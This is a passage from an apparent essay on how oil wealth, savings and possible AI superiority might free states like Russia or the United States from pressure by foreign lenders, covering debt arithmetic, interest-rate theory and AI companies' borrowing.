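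Petrostates got into 0.69 disputes a year on average, compared with 0.44 for other states, according to Colgan's book *Petro-Aggression* (2013). They were targets 30% more often than other states but started disputes almost twice as often, so attacks by neighbours who wanted their oil do not fully explain the difference. As with Ross's finding, the pattern is recent. Until about 1970, petrostates were no more prone to conflict than other states.

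Colgan thought oil gave leaders reasons both to risk war and to avoid it. Oil income pays for weapons and for political support at home, so a leader can survive a failed war. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after eight years of war with Iran and then a defeat in Kuwait, until a foreign army removed him. Argentina's military ruler, who had no such income, fell within days of losing the Falkland Islands. But a war may also interrupt oil exports, and other governments may freeze an oil exporter's assets abroad.

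Which effect is stronger should depend on what the leader wants. Colgan expected revolutionary leaders to be more willing to take risks and to face fewer rivals able to stop them. He counted a government as revolutionary if its leader had taken power through force or mass protest and had then transformed at least three of seven areas of national life, such as property ownership or the relationship between religion and the state. The table gives his estimates of how many disputes a state would start each year if its population, income, number of borders and some other characteristics were average.

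| Government | Not a petrostate | Petrostate |
|---|---|---|
| Not revolutionary | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Revolutionary | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Oil made no clear difference to how often states without revolutionary governments started disputes. A revolutionary petrostate started one about every two and a half years, compared with one every nine years for an ordinary state without oil. *Petro-Aggression* puts the gap between revolutionary and other petrostates at about 250%. Oil does not seem to cause the revolutions, since petrostates had revolutionary governments in 15.8% of years and other states in 15.6%.

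The result rests on only 125 years of government by revolutionary petrostates, many of them in the Middle East. It held when Colgan dropped the important countries, such as Iraq and Iran, one at a time, and when he compared each country only with itself at other times. But a few long-serving rulers account for much of the evidence.

Colgan's findings are also hard to apply to lenders because he measured oil exports, not borrowing, and some of his aggressive petrostates were deep in debt. Iraq came out of its war with Iran owing tens of billions of dollars, some of it to Kuwait, which refused to write off the loans. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In that case, debt gave Saddam a reason to attack rather than a reason for caution. DiGiuseppe's finding that creditworthy governments start more disputes also suggests that the important factor is having money to spend, whether it comes from oil or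 from willing lenders.

### How Russia prepared for financial pressure

Colgan acknowledged that his theory does not describe Russia well. The revolution that ended communist rule brought in a government that wanted better relations with the West. Russia became more aggressive later, under Vladimir Putin, who took office by appointment and election. Putin's government is not revolutionary by Colgan's definition, so oil should have had little effect on its aggression.

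Putin's government had good reason to fear lenders. Russia had defaulted on its rouble debt in August 1998, after investors stopped buying it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments barred its main state banks and oil companies from most long-term borrowing in the West, just as the oil price collapsed. The central bank spent heavily to support the rouble, then let it float in November 2014. By spring 2015, its reserves had fallen to about $356 billion.

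Russia's government then set out to need less foreign money. From 2017 its budget rule assumed an oil price of about $40 a barrel. If oil sold for $70, the government used the tax on the other $30 to buy foreign currency for the National Wealth Fund, its savings fund. By February 2022 Russia's reserves had reached about $630 billion, and government debt was under 20% of GDP. The central bank had also cut the dollar's share of the reserves from more than 40% in 2017 to about 10%, replacing dollars mostly with euros, yuan and gold.

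Share prices in Moscow fell by a third on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, but Putin continued the invasion. The fall in American shares that preceded Trump's retreat over Greenland was much smaller, at about 2%.

### Why the frozen reserves did not stop the war

Within days, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, nearly half the total. A foreign-currency reserve is a claim on someone abroad, who can refuse to honour it. Russia had expected trouble from the American government and moved reserves into euros, but European governments joined the freeze. Russia kept control of its yuan and the gold in its own vaults.

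This financial coercion was far larger than what Britain faced in 1956, and for a few weeks it looked as if it might work. The rouble had lost about a third of its value by mid-March. The central bank raised its interest rate to 20%, restricted withdrawals of foreign currency and made exporters sell most of their foreign earnings for roubles. By early April the rouble was back near its pre-invasion level.

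Russia did not need foreign lenders in 2022 because it earned so much from oil and gas. It ran a record current account surplus of more than $200 billion that year, as energy prices had jumped and imports had fallen. In one year, foreigners therefore paid Russia a net sum equal to more than two-thirds of the Russian assets they had frozen. Britain also had a surplus in 1956, but unlike Russia it had a fixed exchange rate to defend. When sanctions blocked its payments on foreign bonds in June 2022, Russia defaulted on foreign-currency debt for the first time since 1918. The default had very little effect because Russia was not planning to borrow from those investors again.

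Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, a Belgian custodian. It held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). In an August letter, EU foreign ministers revived the idea of seizing the assets, while acknowledging that no member state should bear undue financial risk, according to Blackburn's *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (2026). In September Russia's central bank challenged an EU regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

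The freeze has helped fund Ukraine's war effort, though the governments that imposed it first hoped for a different effect. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from earnings on the frozen assets, which are part of the savings Russia had built up to protect itself.

### How Russia has paid for the war

At first Russia could rely on energy revenue and savings, but both have shrunk relative to its needs. At the beginning of 2022, the part of the National Wealth Fund that the government could readily spend was worth about $113 billion. By 1 November 2026 it was worth $44.4 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, almost all in yuan and gold, according to finance ministry figures in Kashevarova (2026), *Объем Фонда национального благосостояния России превысил 13 трлн рублей*. The fund's headline value of $162.1 billion overstates what the government can readily spend,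 because the rest is in investments that it cannot quickly turn into cash.

The federal deficit for January to October 2026 was 5.23 trillion roubles, or 2.3% of GDP, compared with 3.6 trillion planned for the whole year. At that pace, the liquid part of the fund would cover the deficit for about seven months. Charter'97's *Russia's Budget Deficit Has Increased* (2026) reports that oil and gas revenue was 14% lower than a year earlier, while other revenue was 19% higher. The war with Iran eventually helped the budget by raising oil prices. *Venäjän kasvavat sotamenot ovat syrjäyttäneet muita menoja ja syöneet säästöjä* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that this brought energy revenue back to growth in October, but that spending over the ten months still rose faster (13%) than total revenue (11%).

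A deficit of that size would be modest for the United States, whose own is about 6% of GDP, but Russia has far fewer potential lenders. It sells its bonds mainly to Russian banks, the largest of which the state controls, and capital controls and sanctions leave them few better uses for the money. The banks still charge high interest, partly because the central bank raised its main rate as high as 21% in 2024 to fight inflation. *Butter melted down into guns* (Belkin, 2026) describes this as high interest on a small debt. A government that owes 20% of GDP at 15% interest pays 3% of GDP a year, as much as one that owes 75% at 4%.

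Ordinary Russians are paying more of the cost of the war. The government raised value-added tax from 20% to 22% in January 2026, and Belkin reports that its draft 2027 budget cuts social spending to fund the war. *Dette kan prege Russland i flere tiår* (Nordmo, 2026) reports that the mix of tax rises, spending cuts and borrowing could burden the country well into the 2030s, even if the fighting ends long before then.

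Russia has thus become less of a rentier state during the war. Energy brought in over 40% of federal revenue in 2022 and less than a quarter in 2025. According to rentier theory, people who pay more tax demand more say in government, but Russians have gained no more say so far. Repression probably explains much of this, and a few years may be too short to test the theory. The war was still expensive, but the government did not depend on foreign lenders, so Putin could decide to make Russians pay for it without foreign investors forcing him to do so sooner.

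### States that have money and stay restrained

Norway has a far stronger financial position than Russia ever did. Its sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion, for a population of under six million, and could pay off the government's entire debt. Yet Norwegians pay high taxes. The government puts its oil revenue into the fund, which invests only abroad, and follows a guideline of spending about 3% of the fund's value each year. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when companies found large oil fields there in 1969, so voters and parliament controlled the money from the start.

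Norway is a weak guide to how a dominant state would behave, because it is too small to coerce its neighbours and relies on NATO for its defence. It has used force, but in Libya in 2011 its wealth did not lead it to act alone. Its aircraft dropped almost 600 bombs there as part of a NATO campaign that followed a UN Security Council resolution.

Autocracies can also show restraint. Hagerdal (2021) points out that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are deeply autocratic but have started few disputes, kept fairly limited armed forces and sided with the United States. They do not need loans, but they depend on American protection, which may be why they are cautious. This description also fits the past better than the last decade. In March 2015, two months after a new Saudi king took the throne, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates began bombing Yemen. The United Nations estimated that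 the war there had caused about 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, more than half of them from causes such as hunger and disease. Saudi Arabia had already been rich for forty years when the bombing began. The recent changes were in its leadership and in Yemen, where a rebel movement had seized the capital.

Around 1950 the United States was a dominant state that did not need foreign lenders and was lending to nearly everyone else. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, and it also helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. American leaders treated foreigners according to how they saw the Cold War in each place, and no creditor had a say in the aid or the coups.

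### Would needing lenders have restrained Russia?

Russia has also had periods when it badly needed foreign money. Yegor Gaidar, who ran its economic policy in 1992, later argued that the Soviet Union did not use force to keep Eastern Europe in 1989 partly because it needed Western loans after the oil price collapsed in the mid-1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not want to use force anyway, so the loans may have mattered less than Gaidar thought. In the mid-1990s, a similar need did not stop Russia from using force in the breakaway republic of Chechnya. The IMF approved loans to Russia of about $6.8 billion in 1995 and $10 billion in 1996, while the Russian army was destroying much of Grozny, the Chechen capital. Western governments cared more about keeping President Boris Yeltsin in power than about stopping the war.

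A lender's leverage does little for the victims of a war unless the lender chooses to use it for them. Putin might also have gone ahead with the 2022 invasion even if Russia had had half the reserves and twice the debt, because he seems to have expected a short war that would not need much money.

Savings and export income more plausibly affected how long Russia could continue the war after that expectation failed. Colgan describes something similar in Iran, where Ayatollah Khomeini kept fighting Iraq for six years after Iraq offered to settle in 1982, despite opposition at home. Britain did not have that long in 1956, and left Egypt within two months of invading. Financial independence does not give a government a reason to harm foreigners, and most states that have it start no more disputes than others. But when a leader wants a war and no court, parliament or rival can stop it, having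 enough money removes one of the few remaining reasons to end it early.

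## How could AI superiority free a state from market pressure?

Russia's savings and energy exports let it keep fighting without foreign lenders, but the savings ran down and it could not control the oil price. AI superiority is a lead in AI large enough to give a state far more economic and military capacity than any rival. A state with such a lead might have an income that kept growing. It could then escape market pressure by needing less of other people's money or by leaving them with no good way to withhold it.

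### From citizens to creditors

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI to oil. Most rich states depend on taxes from their people's work, so they gain from having educated and productive citizens, who can use that dependence to bargain for rights and services. If AI did the work, the state could tax the companies that owned the AI, and would have less reason to fund schools or listen to people whose taxes no longer supported it. Drago and Laine expect this effect to be stronger than in oil states, because AI will keep improving and cannot run out.

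*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about taxes and extends it to soldiers, police and officials. These people can refuse orders, which restrains even a dictator as long as the state needs humans in those jobs.

Neither work discusses foreign lenders. Drago and Laine mention foreigners as buyers of an oil state's exports, and Kulveit and colleagues mention rival states, whose competition pushes governments to adopt AI. Extending their arguments from citizens to creditors is therefore an inference. It assumes that anyone who supplies something a state needs has some influence over it. Lenders have this influence because they supply money, and they could lose it if AI gave the state enough money of its own, which it might.

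The problem with this inference is that lenders supply capital, not labour. AI weakens workers by letting capital do their jobs, which makes capital more useful. Drago and Laine themselves write in *The Intelligence Curse* that the scramble to exploit AI would need so much investment that "everyone needs to woo holders of capital". A state whose companies must build data centres, power stations and robot factories before earning anything from them may become more dependent on investors, at least until the returns arrive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Investors could interrupt that progress if they lost patience and stopped funding it partway through.

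### Public revenue from AI

For AI income to replace borrowing, AI companies must earn large profits, the state must be able to tax them, and its spending must not rise just as fast.

AI could reduce a state's tax revenue by shifting income from labour to capital, if the state taxes capital at a lower rate. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%. On a GDP of $100, it collects $15 from labour and $6 from capital, or $21. If AI cuts labour's share to 20%, the same tax rates bring in $5 and $12, or $17. GDP would have to grow by about 24% for the government to collect as much as before. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, has warned that productivity gains from AI could reduce US federal revenue because the government generally taxes capital more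 lightly than labour, Fortune (2026) reports.

In this example, raising the tax on capital income from 15% to 20% would make up the loss. The obstacle is political, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments. Oil income seems to have strengthened dictators only once their states had nationalised the industry and could collect the income. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine compare this with Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. They write that the intelligence curse is taking hold if rich countries' budgets come to look like these.

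How far AI revenue would free a state from lenders also depends on what the state spends. People who lost their wages to AI would need support, and paying for it would take up much of the new revenue. AI revenue would therefore free a state most if the state kept the money for itself and left those people without support, which is the outcome Drago and Laine fear for citizens.

### Can a state outgrow its debt?

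Even a government that collected no extra tax could become less dependent on lenders if the economy grew much faster than its debt. Economists usually measure debt as a percentage of GDP, called the debt ratio, and it changes from year to year like this:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) + primary deficit

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP, both before subtracting inflation. The primary deficit is what the government borrows for everything except interest, as a percentage of GDP. Interest adds to the debt, while growth shrinks it relative to GDP. The table starts from a debt of 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 3%.

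| Interest rate (r) | Growth (g) | Debt ratio after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 103% |
| 4% | 10% | about 97.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 103% |

The United States is close to the top row. According to Fortune (2026), the average interest rate on its debt was 3.316% in February 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, expected growth of 3.9% that year and 3.8% the next. With that gap between growth and interest, a debt of 100% of GDP shrinks by only about half a percentage point of GDP a year, while a primary deficit of 3% of GDP adds 3 points.

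In the middle row, growth of 10% shrinks the debt even though the government keeps overspending. This depends on lenders still accepting 4% interest in an economy growing at 10%. If they demand 10%, the debt stops shrinking.

### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why lenders would probably demand higher interest rates. Someone who expects to be five times richer in ten years has little reason to save today, because an extra $1,000 matters more to them now than it will then. They may prefer to borrow and spend some of their future income early. If most people think this way, they save less and try to borrow more, so interest rates rise.

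The simplest version of this idea is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + (growth of consumption ÷ σ)

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Impatience, ρ (rho), is how much people prefer to have something now rather than later, and σ (sigma) measures how willing they are to let their consumption vary over time in return for interest. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, which is not far from the rate in rich countries when Chow and colleagues wrote. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, implies a rate of 31%.

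Putting these rates into the debt formula shows how little a boom might help. Inflation raises r and g alike, so using real rates gives the same answer. The table again starts from a debt of 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 3%, and assumes that the government pays the new rate on its whole debt. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2.

| σ | Interest rate at 30% growth | Debt ratio after one year |
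|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | about 127% |
| 1 | 31% | about 104% |
| 2 | 16% | about 92% |

If σ is 1, the debt ratio rises almost exactly as much as it would with growth of 1%. If σ is 0.5, growth faster than any in history would make the government's debt harder to sustain. The state could outgrow its debt only if σ were well above 1, or if something else kept interest rates down.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and higher rates also tended to come before faster growth. The data come from economies growing at ordinary speeds, so they are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size at 30% growth.

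Chow and colleagues also discuss exceptions to the theory. If AI makes the future richer on average but more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution. If it brings appealing new things to buy, they may want money later as much as they do now. Either effect would hold interest rates down. But people who think AI may kill everyone have less reason to save, so a government could face higher rates without any extra growth to help pay them.

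### What a government gains from its old bonds

A government that has already borrowed at fixed rates does benefit from a boom, because interest on its old bonds stays the same when market rates rise. Suppose growth and market rates both jump from 4% to 10%. The debt is 100% of GDP and carries 4% interest, and a fifth of it falls due at the end of each year. The government refinances that part at 10% and runs a primary deficit of 3% throughout.

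The debt ratio falls to 97.5% after one year and 96.6% after two. It then rises as the cheap bonds mature, and after five years it is back at about 100.5%. If the whole debt had paid 10% from the start, the ratio would have reached 115%, so the old bonds save the government about 14.5% of GDP. The government keeps that gain, but the ratio then climbs by three points a year, as it would have without the boom.

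The gain comes at bondholders' expense. When yields rise from 4% to 10%, the price of a perpetual bond falls from $100 to $40. Foreigners own about 30% of Treasuries, so they would bear a substantial part of the loss, even though the government would have made every promised payment.

The American government would lose some of this advantage quickly. In August 2026 it owed about $32 trillion to outside investors and had to refinance $9.7 trillion of debt in that fiscal year, according to Axios' *America's capital crunch* (2026). That is about 30% of the total, compared with 20% in the example. Its 30-year bonds, though, would keep saving it a little money for decades.

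### The case for modest growth

Even a small rise in growth, well short of explosive growth, could help public finances. Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig estimate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, American debt would be about 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%. This estimate assumes that real interest rates eventually rise as much as growth does.

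The improvement comes from a smaller primary deficit. Faster growth raises incomes, and so tax revenue, without adding as much to spending. Spending on Medicare, the health programme for older people, depends mainly on how many people reach 65, and pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages. *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the CBO made a similar calculation before the 2025 tax cuts, in which faster growth left debt at 113% of GDP by 2055 instead of 156%.

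Both results would greatly ease the pressure on the US Treasury, but neither would make the government independent of markets. The debt would still be larger than the economy, and the government would have to keep refinancing it. Congress might also give the money away. Kung and Paron note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

Even half a percentage point is far more than the CBO expects. In its 2026 outlook, it forecast that wider use of AI would speed up productivity growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, while an ageing population held back the supply of workers, the journalists Lawder and Cowan reported.

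### Savings with nowhere better to go

A state could borrow cheaply during a boom if enough savers wanted safety more than a share of the profits. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the same model, shares return over 20 percentage points more than safe assets.

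In models of this kind, AI enriches people who own shares and other risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend later, so they save more. With growth of 11% and an interest rate of zero, a debt of 100% of GDP would fall to about 93% in a year despite a primary deficit of 3% of GDP. At those rates, the government could run a primary deficit of almost 10% of GDP every year without raising the debt ratio.

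For this to protect a dominant state from foreign lenders, foreigners must want its bonds in particular. They must have money to save, see no equally safe bonds elsewhere, and believe that the state will not freeze or confiscate their holdings. A large lead in AI could help with the second condition by making other countries' economies look weaker and their bonds less safe. According to Brookings, foreigners have been the largest single source of finance for the American budget and current account deficits, so their lack of alternatives already benefits the United States. AI superiority would add to the privilege the country already gets from the dollar.

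Some evidence on how bond investors respond to AI comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which tracked Treasury yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI.

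At first sight this contradicts the theory that faster growth raises interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi list several explanations for the same pattern:

- investors may expect AI to slow the growth of consumption;
- they may think a catastrophe, or a world where nobody lacks anything, has become less likely;
- the gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or leave the buyers of safe bonds poorer;
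- investors may expect AI to improve public finances, which is the view that Kung and Paron take.

The last two would help a dominant state borrow, but the first would not, and Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot distinguish between them. In any case, a movement of 0.1 percentage points is tiny compared with how far 30% growth should move interest rates in either direction. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, one of the economists behind the high-rate theory, was still discussing in March 2026 why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Most bond investors therefore do not seem to have expected explosive growth.

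### Producing at home what the country used to import

A country whose AI and robots could make everything it now buys abroad would not have to earn or borrow foreign money to pay for imports. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most developed argument that one country could get that far ahead, but it does not discuss lenders.

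The argument starts from a change in how economies grow. Today a country cannot quickly turn output into more workers. With AI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers still. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In the simplest version, a country's output after t years is:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2, another with 1, and k is 0.05. At first, the larger country grows at 10% a year and the smaller one at 5%. After five years the larger country's output is three times the smaller one's, and after nine years it is eleven times.

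Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as a group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. According to Forethought, a country could safely stop trading with the others only if it produced more than half of world output. A share that large is conceivable, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

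A country of that size would have little need for foreigners' savings. If everyone in the world saved the same fraction of their income, foreigners would have three times as much to lend as Americans when the United States produces a quarter of world output. If the US share rose to 70%, Americans would have more than twice as much to lend as everyone else combined.

But replacing imports does not by itself end foreign borrowing. A country borrows from abroad when it invests more than it saves. If Americans save $6 trillion in a year and want to invest $7 trillion, the other $1 trillion must come from foreigners, however many of its own chips and cars the country makes. Rushing to build data centres and robots adds to investment, so a country pursuing self-sufficiency could at first borrow more from abroad. No country can yet make everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden end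 to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, and considers it more plausible that a leader would separate from the others gradually.

Another limit of self-sufficiency is that it would protect a government only from foreign financial pressure. A state that had stopped borrowing abroad could ignore a threat like the one Britain faced over Suez, but its own banks and pension funds could still push up its borrowing costs by selling its bonds, as British pension funds did in 2022. The United States would remain exposed to such sales because Americans already own most Treasuries.

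### Making other countries depend on its AI

A state that leads in AI might instead sell it so widely that other governments could not risk a quarrel with it. This resembles current American policy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) refers to "establishing global dominance through technology exports". If another country's hospitals, banks and armies ran on American AI, its government would hesitate to put pressure on the United States by selling Treasuries. Similarly, West Germany held on to its dollars in the 1960s because it needed American troops.

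The threat to cut off access would work only if other countries had no good substitute and the leader could cut off one customer without frightening the rest. It would deter governments more than it would deter private investors. A fund manager in Copenhagen who expects American inflation will sell Treasuries even if Danish hospitals need American software, unless the Danish government intervenes.

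Competition between sellers could weaken the leader's position. AI can design a better robot, but building it still takes people, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Forethought gives the example of American AI instructing workers in German factories. If only one American company sold such AI, it could charge enough to take most of the gains. If several competed, the Germans might keep most of the gains, and the new machines would be in Germany, where the government could tax what they produced.

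Selling the technology also helps others copy it. According to Forethought, even OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 in 2024 made similar systems easier to reproduce, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American methods. A government could ban exports to prevent this, but its companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese rivals. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. That effort would conflict with a plan to sell the technology to everyone else.

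### Capital controls that people cannot evade

Britain's controls on moving money abroad leaked in 1956, partly because it was hard to tell whether an importer who paid a bill early feared a devaluation. AI could check every invoice against world prices, shipping records and the company's past behaviour, and block payments that looked suspicious. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make state surveillance much wider and more accurate. They also observe that governments decide which contracts courts will enforce and can regulate new kinds of money. Their concern is power over citizens, but the same tools would work on anyone trying to move money abroad.

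Effective controls could also let growth reduce the debt after all. If banks and savers had to keep their money at home and had few places to put it other than government debt, the government could pay them 4% while the economy grew at 10%, as in the middle row of the first debt table. Russia's wartime controls did not achieve this because inflation kept interest rates high.

Capital controls can trap money already in the country, but they cannot make investors bring more. Suppose a foreign investor sees a 10% chance each year that the government will trap their money and cost them 30% of it. They would need about three extra percentage points of yield to cover the expected loss. Other investors would leave at the first rumour of controls. The state must therefore be able to do without new foreign money before it imposes controls, and if it issues a reserve currency, that currency would probably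 lose its reserve status. People trying to evade the controls would also have AI, though it might be much worse than the government's if the state had a large lead.

### Cheaper military force

Finally, AI could weaken lenders' hold on a government by reducing what it has to borrow for a war. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so seize power without human supporters. The paper is about domestic coups, but a leader who no longer needed soldiers' consent could also attack another country more easily, and might not need to call up reservists or raise taxes to pay them. In 1968, the need to call up reservists and raise taxes was an obstacle to sending another 206,000 Americans to Vietnam.

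How much a state saves by automating its military depends on what its rivals do. An army of drones and data centres still costs a great deal to build. If other states build their own, each may spend as much as before and get more weapons for the money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competition as one of the strongest reasons for states to automate. War would become much cheaper only for a state so far ahead that it could win quickly with a small part of its forces.

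Lenders also object to wars for reasons other than government spending. The war with Iran raised American yields mostly through oil prices and inflation, and cheaper drones would not have restored the oil supply unless they had also reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Cheaper force would matter most against a poor country with little trade. Lenders already have little reason to object to such a war, and with an automated army the attacker would avoid the military deaths that might turn its voters against the war.

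### If the gains are slower or more widely shared

Most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth dramatically, as Forethought acknowledges. Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which the median economist did not expect AI to match human intelligence until after 2070, while the median AI researcher expected it before 2050. In another survey, from 2023, 64% of European economists said that AI would raise world growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the next decade, though many added that the increase would be smaller, and 36% expected no change. AI has advanced a great deal since they answered, but they also doubted how quickly better AI would raise output, and advances in capability alone do not resolve that doubt.

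If AI raised growth only modestly, it would do little to free a state from its lenders. Tax revenue would rise somewhat, and the debt might stop growing relative to the economy, but the government would still have to borrow.

Fast growth would not protect a state from foreign lenders if every country shared it, because the protection in the scenarios of home production and foreign dependence comes from the state's lead over others. If every economy grew at 10%, the United States would still produce a quarter of world output, and foreigners would still have three quarters of the savings. Other governments would also become richer, so their bonds would compete better with Treasuries, and interest rates would probably rise everywhere.

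In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine do not expect one state to pull far ahead. They think robotics and a shortage of training data for many tasks will slow AI down, so the first country to use AI to improve AI would not automatically gain an enormous lead. Several powers would then have AI of similar quality. A government that disliked how the United States treated it could buy its AI from someone else, though it would still have to find somewhere as safe as Treasuries to keep its savings.

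## Has AI so far made the United States more or less dependent on markets?

So far AI has made the United States more dependent on investors, because its companies are spending heavily on data centres before most of the expected income has arrived. The AI boom has also given foreigners a strong reason to keep their money in the country. The boom has done little for the federal budget, and the government still borrows several times as much as the AI companies do.

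### How companies pay for the data centres

Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft since 2023 at $1.1 trillion, with another $745 billion expected in 2026. At first these companies paid for most of this out of profits from advertising, online shopping and cloud computing, but for some of them profits no longer cover it.

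Free cash flow is the money a company's business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to cover the gap. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both had negative free cash flow by the end of October 2026, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on figures compiled by Bloomberg. Oracle's had turned negative earlier. Oracle expects to return to positive cash flow by 2028, and is asking suppliers for credit and customers for payment in advance.

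Amazon, Microsoft and those three companies have also promised to spend more than $3 trillion, with $1.3 trillion going to leases and $1.9 trillion to other purchases. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta's is more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not started yet, some of which run for 30 years. The total is growing quickly. In July The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reported that lower total for the same companies except Oracle.

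These commitments are not all debt, and some have nothing to do with AI. The companies can meet many of them out of future revenue. But a company that has signed a 30-year lease cannot easily cut back when investors become reluctant to lend, so the commitments make companies more dependent on investors.

Borrowing has grown with the spending. Morgan Stanley expected companies around the world to sell nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Zawya's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500bln in 2026, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). They had sold about $236 billion by the end of May.

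AI developers without large profits rely more on shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Some developers also get money from their own suppliers. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a developer that promises to buy $15 billion of its chips. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an IMF review of 14 such "circular" deals since 2023. Investors supplied about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a developer's sales disappoint, the investor may lose the money it invested and lent, as well as a customer.

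### How much of the money is foreign?

The foreign share of this finance is hard to establish, because companies do not report the nationality of everyone who buys their bonds and shares through funds. Foreigners owned a little under a fifth of all American shares in 2025. They probably own a similar share of the biggest AI companies, since these make up much of any fund that tracks the American market, but that is a guess.

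Some companies have borrowed abroad. Alphabet issued $31 billion of debt early in 2026 and then raised another $17 billion by selling bonds in euros and Canadian dollars, according to index.vn's *Big Tech's $725 billion AI investment push*. About a third of that borrowing was therefore in foreign currency. Currency is only a rough sign of who lent the money, because foreigners also buy dollar bonds and Americans can buy bonds in euros.

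Governments in the Persian Gulf have invested more visibly. In January 2025 MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI, Oracle and Japan's SoftBank as a founding investor in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought a stake in Anthropic later that year. Shareholders cannot demand their money back as lenders can, but a company that hopes to raise more from them has reason to keep them happy. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company.

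That would be influence over a company rather than over the American government. The Gulf states also depend on the United States for defence, as West Germany did in the 1960s.

### Does AI borrowing raise Treasury yields?

Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with the government for savings. Suppose investors have $3 trillion to lend long-term, and the government and ordinary companies want to borrow that much. If AI companies want to borrow another $500 billion, yields have to rise until people save more, foreigners bring in more money or other borrowers drop their plans.

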